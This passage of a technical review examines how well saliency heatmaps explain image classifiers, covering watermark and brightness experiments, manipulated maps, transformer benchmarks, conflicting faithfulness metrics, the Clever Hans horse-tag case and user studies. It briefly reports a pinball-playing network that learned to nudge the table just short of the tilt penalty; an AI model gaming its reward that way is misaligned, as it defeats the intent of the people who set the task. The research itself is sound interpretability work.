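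The test assumes that the network finds no evidence for a class in the other three photographs, which may be wrong. In 2022 Rao and colleagues removed the need for this assumption by also changing the network so that the score for a class could depend only on its own quarter. Any attribution elsewhere must then be an error.

FunnyBirds, from 2023, uses computer-generated birds with parts such as beaks and wings. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, which leaves no hole in the picture, and measure how the score changes. Danese and colleagues' artificial scenes are even simpler. Each network has to detect a small checkerboard among other patterns, so the heatmap should highlight the checkerboard.

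Rashid and colleagues replaced the network with a formula. It returns the proportion of the object's pixels that are visible, so every pixel of the object has the same known attribution and all the others have zero. ShapBPT did better than the older method, which uses rectangular regions, when both were given the same number of runs. But this formula suits a method that follows the edges of objects, and it has no interactions between pixels, which are the main reason methods disagree.

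*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the true attribution by changing the input and recording how the model responds. This works for more kinds of model, but it could favour perturbation methods, which compute almost the same thing.

### Watermarks and brightness

In February 2026 a test with planted watermarks challenged one of the main uses of heatmaps, finding out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs, with a translucent watermark that played a different role in each of three training sets:

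- In the confounded set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it was evidence for "dog".
- In the balanced set, half the images of each animal had it, so it was useless as evidence.
- In the third set, no image had it.

The networks trained on the confounded set did rely on the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. These networks did so 92 per cent of the time on images like those they had trained on, but only 79 per cent of the time on the balanced images. The networks trained on the balanced set did so 89 per cent of the time on both kinds of images.

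The researchers then made two versions of each test image, with and without the watermark, and computed heatmaps with five methods. They divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the same average over the whole image. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the networks that learned to use the watermark.

The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever dataset the network had trained on. The table shows what percentage of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. The last two rows are controls that use no network. One is an edge-detection filter, and the other treats the image's own pixel values as attributions.

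| Method | Whether the test image has the watermark | Whether training was confounded or balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 45 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 |
| GradientSHAP (averages over several baselines) | 63 | 2 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67 | 3 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54 | 3 |
| Edge filter | 39 | 0 |
| Raw image | 51 | 0 |

The ratio was slightly but consistently higher for the confounded networks, so the heatmaps contained some information about the training. But the ratio was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark. Someone who saw a bright watermark on a single heatmap could not have told which kind of network the heatmap came from.

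Clark and colleagues then inverted the brightness code, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. The pictures showed the same content and the networks were as accurate as before. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and the epsilon rule now mostly gave the watermark less attribution than they gave the same area without it. Only the deconvnet and the alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark.

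A second experiment used 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded set, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were lighter. The networks again learned the shortcut, and their accuracy fell from 97 to 64 per cent on balanced images. Yet for every method except the deconvnet, the share of attribution given to lightness depended mainly on the test image's brightness, whatever the network had learned.

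Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mostly on how much a feature stands out in the image. Their evidence is strong for methods that multiply by the pixel value. With a black baseline, these methods favour bright pixels by design, and inverting the code turns a bright watermark into a dark one. They did not test perturbation methods or class activation maps, and they used only one kind of convolutional network.

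It is also unclear what the heatmaps should have shown. A network trained on the balanced set may use the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract its effect from the fur underneath. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the watermark, even though it doesn't indicate which animal is pictured. Clark and colleagues want attributions to indicate which features are informative about the class, which is a stricter requirement than faithfulness. But suppression can't explain the results for networks that never saw a watermark in training, whose heatmaps highlighted it the most.

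### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues made slight changes to photographs that left the network's label the same but produced very different heatmaps. Dombrowski and colleagues also chose in advance what the new heatmap would look like. Sarpong and Commey describe this weakness as well documented.

Such changes are possible because a score's slope can change sharply while its value barely changes. Take a score with one input, S = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). At x = 0 the slope is 11. At x = 0.00314 the score has risen by only 0.003, but the slope is −9, so a gradient map would change from strong positive to strong negative sensitivity. Dombrowski and colleagues attributed the changes in heatmaps to this kind of curvature and found that smoothing the network's activation functions made them harder to manipulate.

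Both slopes in the example are correct, so a changed map does not prove that the method is unfaithful. It does mean that whoever supplies the image can influence the explanation. An inspector who relies on heatmaps from a company's own test images would have no protection against this.

Kindermans and colleagues changed some heatmaps without exploiting curvature, by adding a constant to every image and cancelling it in the network's first layer. If the constant differs from pixel to pixel, it can even add a pattern to a heatmap of gradient times input without affecting any prediction.

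### Tests on vision transformers

Most of the older results come from convolutional networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them transformers, with the same 1,000 photographs. These are some of the results for a standard vision transformer:

| Method | Highest point inside the box around the object | Change under slight noise (lower is more stable) | Faithfulness estimate |
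|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93% | 1.94 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 87% | 1.68 | −0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 85% | 0.70 | −0.034 |
| AttnLRP | 83% | 0.93 | −0.025 |
| Occlusion | 76% | 1.00 | 0.079 |
| RISE | 73% | 0.19 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 65% | 2.69 | −0.050 |
| Attention rollout | 64% | 0.09 | −0.120 |

The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the attribution of a group of pixels and the effect of covering that group. Attention rollout had the most stable maps and the lowest estimate, probably because its maps are nearly flat and depend little on the image. RISE and occlusion had the highest estimates, but they build their maps by covering pixels, as the test itself does.

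The box test was easy to pass because the objects were large and central. A random point fell inside the box 61 per cent of the time. On Swin-B, a transformer with local attention windows, Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the box in every image, but only 51 per cent of its attribution lay on the object itself. No method placed more than 60 per cent of its attribution on the object on any network.

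The ranking of the methods also depended on the network. For the box test, the average rank correlation across the eight networks was only 0.35. On one transformer with a simplified form of attention, Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the box in 55 per cent of images, less often than a random point was.

Faithfulness correlation, a widely used test, could not separate the methods. It covers random sets of pixels and checks whether the total attribution of each set predicts the change in the output. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets for each image, and a correlation across 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically lies about 0.23 from zero. The correlations for single images varied by almost exactly that much, so they look like pure noise. Each set contained only 224 of the 50,176 pixels, which was probably too few to affect the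 output.

The researchers also removed the signs from all the heatmaps before testing them, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. This puts methods with signed attributions at a disadvantage in both faithfulness tests.

Removal tests show clearer differences on transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out an image's 196 patches one by one, first from most to least important and then in reverse. The larger the gap between the two resulting curves, the better the map. On ImageNet the gap was 0.27 for attention rollout, 0.34 for LRP, 0.37 for AGCAM and 0.38 for the paper's own method, BiCAM. But AGCAM did slightly better than BiCAM when the most important patches were removed first, so BiCAM's lead came entirely from the reverse order.

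Some new methods are trained to do well on such tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network, AHA, to rank an image's pixels by importance, and reports that it beat older methods in most removal tests on two vision transformers. Because AHA's training resembled the tests, the researchers also tried it on ROAD and on outlines of objects, and it did well on both. They averaged their main results over black, average-colour and blurred filling, so AHA's lead does not depend on a single choice of filling.

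### Whether the tests agree

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. *DocXEval* (2026) found more agreement for models that read documents. Five faithfulness measures ranked methods similarly, including AOPC, the faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation, which had failed on photographs. But two measures did not correlate with the rest. One was infidelity, the average squared error in using the attributions to predict how the score responds to changes in the input.

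Agreement between several removal tests is weak confirmation, because they use the same damaged inputs. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a test is faulty. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the common measures infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give better scores to opposite explanations of the same prediction. Sufficiency is how little the probability falls when only the highlighted region remains, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when that region is removed.

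For example, suppose a network gives a bird a probability of 0.9 when its beak, wing and tail are all visible, and these probabilities otherwise:

| Highlighted region | Only this region visible | Everything else visible |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A map that highlights the beak scores better on sufficiency, because the probability falls by 0.3 when only the beak is visible and by 0.6 when only the wing is visible. A map that highlights the wing scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the wing lowers the probability by 0.3 and removing the beak lowers it by 0.1. Both measurements are accurate. The wing matters more in the whole picture because the model uses it together with the tail.

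Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying its purpose. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a watermark needs comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when the watermark is removed, while cropping an image without changing its label calls for sufficiency.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that most tests track the score of one class, while people often ask why the network chose one class over another. For an image of a sports car, their test removes the pixels that supposedly favoured "sports car" over "convertible" and tracks the difference between the two probabilities. A map that highlights the wheels could do well on an ordinary deletion test but badly on this one, since convertibles have wheels too.

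## What people can do with heatmaps

Automatic tests compare a heatmap with the model without anyone having to read the heatmap. But people want heatmaps for practical jobs, such as finding a fault in a classifier or deciding whether to believe a prediction. In the best-known success, people used heatmaps to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright notice.

### The horse photographs

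*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) extended LRP to Fisher vector classifiers, a more elaborate kind of bag of visual words. One of these classifiers had learned to recognize 20 types of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used to compare image classifiers.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5 per cent and the network 81.6, so there was no sign of a problem in the scores. Average precision is 100 per cent if a classifier ranks every photograph with a horse above every photograph without one.

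In the heatmaps of one horse photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small tag in the bottom left corner naming the source of the picture. The researchers then checked the data and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20 per cent of the horse photographs. The collection came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark.

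Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some photographs to check whether the classifier used the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer found a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. The researchers used the heatmap to decide what to edit, but the edits are better evidence than the heatmap because their results would be the same even if LRP were unfaithful.

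The tag can't explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. Many of those came from riding competitions, where the classifier relied on the hurdles. It also recognised boats mainly by the water. For a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

Researchers call such behaviour a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that became famous around 1900 because it could supposedly count. The copyright tag was an easy example to find because it was visible, always in roughly the same place, and obviously unrelated to horses. The researchers also had a second classifier whose heatmap looked sensible.

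### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can look carefully at a heatmap for every image in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps first:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 values.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Have a person look at the groups and decide whether any of them is suspicious.

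For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, this produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, source tags in upright photographs, and source tags in wide photographs.

SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the software had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

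So heatmaps can reveal an unknown fault, at least to people who built the method and have a whole dataset to search. The grouping compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best on evidence that appears in the same place each time, as the tags and the padding did. A misleading object that could be anywhere in the picture would probably be harder to find.

In another experiment, Lapuschkin and colleagues explained a network that played a pinball video game from the images on the screen. After long training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers. The recorded games showed that the network instead kept the ball in play by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it.

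### Faults that the user doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether an engineer given a faulty network could discover the fault from explanations. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, in which they had planted three kinds of misleading evidence: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty.

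They first checked that the networks relied on this evidence. They took images that a network did not assign to the planted class, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction changed to that class. They counted a network as faulty if the prediction changed more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10 per cent for every kind of planted evidence.

The researchers then measured how similar pairs of heatmaps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. They describe values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

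| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

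The heatmaps highlight the tag when it is in the image and the network relies on it (first row). But they also highlight it to some extent when the network ignores it (second row), so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could reject a sound network. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

The last row represents an engineer who has only images without the tag. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for both networks, so the engineer would get no warning from it. The other three methods produce maps that differ more, but the differences are hard to interpret because gradient maps are noisy, and two separately trained networks would probably produce different maps even if neither had a fault. The maps also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

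None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. A heatmap can highlight the background but can't show that the blur is what matters. Real faults can also involve something that has no single location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner.

### Whether people rejected the faulty network

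Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on misleading evidence.

Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines. The table gives the median ratings:

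| Participants saw | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both been warned and seen TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know what to look for.

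The heatmaps helped a little. People who saw them gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave the faulty one a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a typical participant was undecided about a classifier that should not have been used. The warning didn't change this. TCAV may have worked better because it gives a score for a named concept, whereas people have to work out what the bright area of a heatmap means.

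*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown misleading evidence after all, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Both positions could be right, because a statistical test on many heatmaps could find a difference too slight for anyone to notice in a single heatmap, like the one in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

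If someone already suspects that a network relies on a visible feature, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing heatmaps for images that contain it, using the class that the feature might be evidence for. The person could also erase the feature and run the network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. This would test the suspicion more directly and avoid the false alarms.

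### Evidence for and against every answer

Heatmaps are also meant to help people decide whether a particular prediction is right. Adebayo and colleagues report that a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues found attributions no more effective on image tasks than showing people the most similar training images. Similar images let people compare the new picture with labeled examples, but they don't explain how the network reached its decision.

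Part of the difficulty may be that an explanation usually comes with a recommendation. People tend to accept recommendations, and an explanation can make them more likely to accept even a wrong one. Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the software shows the evidence for and against each possible answer and lets the person choose.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), using Good's weight of evidence. They built on 2021 work by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, who used weight of evidence to explain classifiers and divided the weights into seven grades, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour". Le and colleagues cite ExplainD as a close predecessor, but note that it dealt with only two classes and that its developers didn't evaluate it in an experiment.

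With three classes, a finding has three weights of evidence, one for each class. Suppose expensive, medium-priced and cheap houses are equally common, and 60 per cent of the expensive ones, 30 per cent of the medium-priced ones and 10 per cent of the cheap ones are in a good location. Among houses that are not expensive, 20 per cent are in a good location, so the weight of a good location for "expensive" is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The same calculation gives log(0.3/0.35) = −0.15 for "medium" and log(0.1/0.45) = −1.50 for "cheap".

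Le and colleagues add up the weights of all the features for each class. With more than two classes, this sum is only approximate, even for naive Bayes, because features that are independent within each class are generally not independent within a mixture of two classes, such as "medium or cheap".

They also suggest that a person could multiply each weight by the feature's importance. For example, a skin cancer classifier might give a large weight to dense hair in a close-up photograph of the skin. A doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant could set its importance to 0, which has the same effect as ignoring a feature in ExplainD.

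Their experiment used house prices so that participants didn't need special training. A naive Bayes classifier used six features, such as a house's age and location, to predict whether its price was low, medium or high. Each of the 302 participants judged 12 houses, which the researchers had chosen so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. One group saw the classifier's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only this evidence. The third saw the evidence for all three price categories, without the prediction.

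| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the classifier when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the classifier when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Useful evidence should make people agree with a classifier more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The difference was 22 percentage points for people who saw the evidence for every price, 8 for those who saw the prediction, and 5 for those who saw only the evidence for the prediction. The first group took about as long as the others.

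The Brier score also depends on people's confidence, and on this measure the advantage was statistically significant but small. Someone who always said they were 50 per cent sure of their answer would score 0.25, better than any group's average. The selected houses were hard to judge because the classifier was wrong on half of them, which made it a poor guide.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those who saw the evidence for every price referred to it more often than the others did, and noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". An accurate display of a classifier's evidence can therefore still mislead people when the classifier is wrong about the evidence.

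The results come from laypeople working with one dataset and six named features. The nearest equivalent for images would be a separate heatmap for each class, which would be harder to read because the bright regions aren't named.

### Tracing evidence to the training images

ExplainD could easily trace a naive Bayes term back to training records because the term is calculated from counts of those records. Tracing is harder in a deep network, where every training image can affect every weight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) presents an approximate method for deep networks that shows which parts of which training images influenced a prediction.

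Their method uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is about an image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights shows how training on that image would change them. If a training image and a test image have gradients that point in similar directions, another training step on the first would also reduce the error on the second. With θ for the weights and L for the loss, the similarity is

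$$s = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{training image}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\text{test image})\big).$$

A value of s near 1 means the training image helps with the test image, and a negative value means it hurts. Bacha and George then take the slope of s with respect to each pixel of the training image and draw the slopes as a heatmap, smoothed with SmoothGrad. The heatmap therefore shows how sensitive s is to each pixel, and its values don't add up to s.

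In one example, a network classified a sheep as a dog. The most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep. In the second image, the heatmap highlighted the dog.

An ordinary heatmap can't show that a network relies on a feature missing from the image. Bacha and George, for example, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified image, because there was no square to highlight. The new method picked out training images of sheep with the square and highlighted the square in them.

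Grad-CAM might also have highlighted the square if Bacha and George had applied it to one of those training images. But someone who doesn't suspect the training data wouldn't know which image to look at without the similarity ranking. The researchers already knew about the square, though, and did not test whether other people would find it.

They also tested the heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of small photographs. In each pair, they kept only the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels in one image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. This lowered the loss on the other image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. The advantage was statistically significant when they kept up to 60 per cent of the pixels. The test shows that the highlighted pixels matter for one further training step, but it is weaker evidence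 about what the network learned during its original training.

### Triage and first audits

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal workings of neural networks and its use for AI safety. They judge that attribution methods help with triage (choosing which cases to examine), debugging and initial audits. They consider attributions insufficient for explaining the network's internal computation, because attributions show which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them.

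The survey covers attribution only briefly and reports no new experiments on it, but its conclusion is consistent with both the discovery of the copyright tag and the indecision of participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Barez and colleagues add that researchers can test whether the highlighted part of an input affects the output by removing it.
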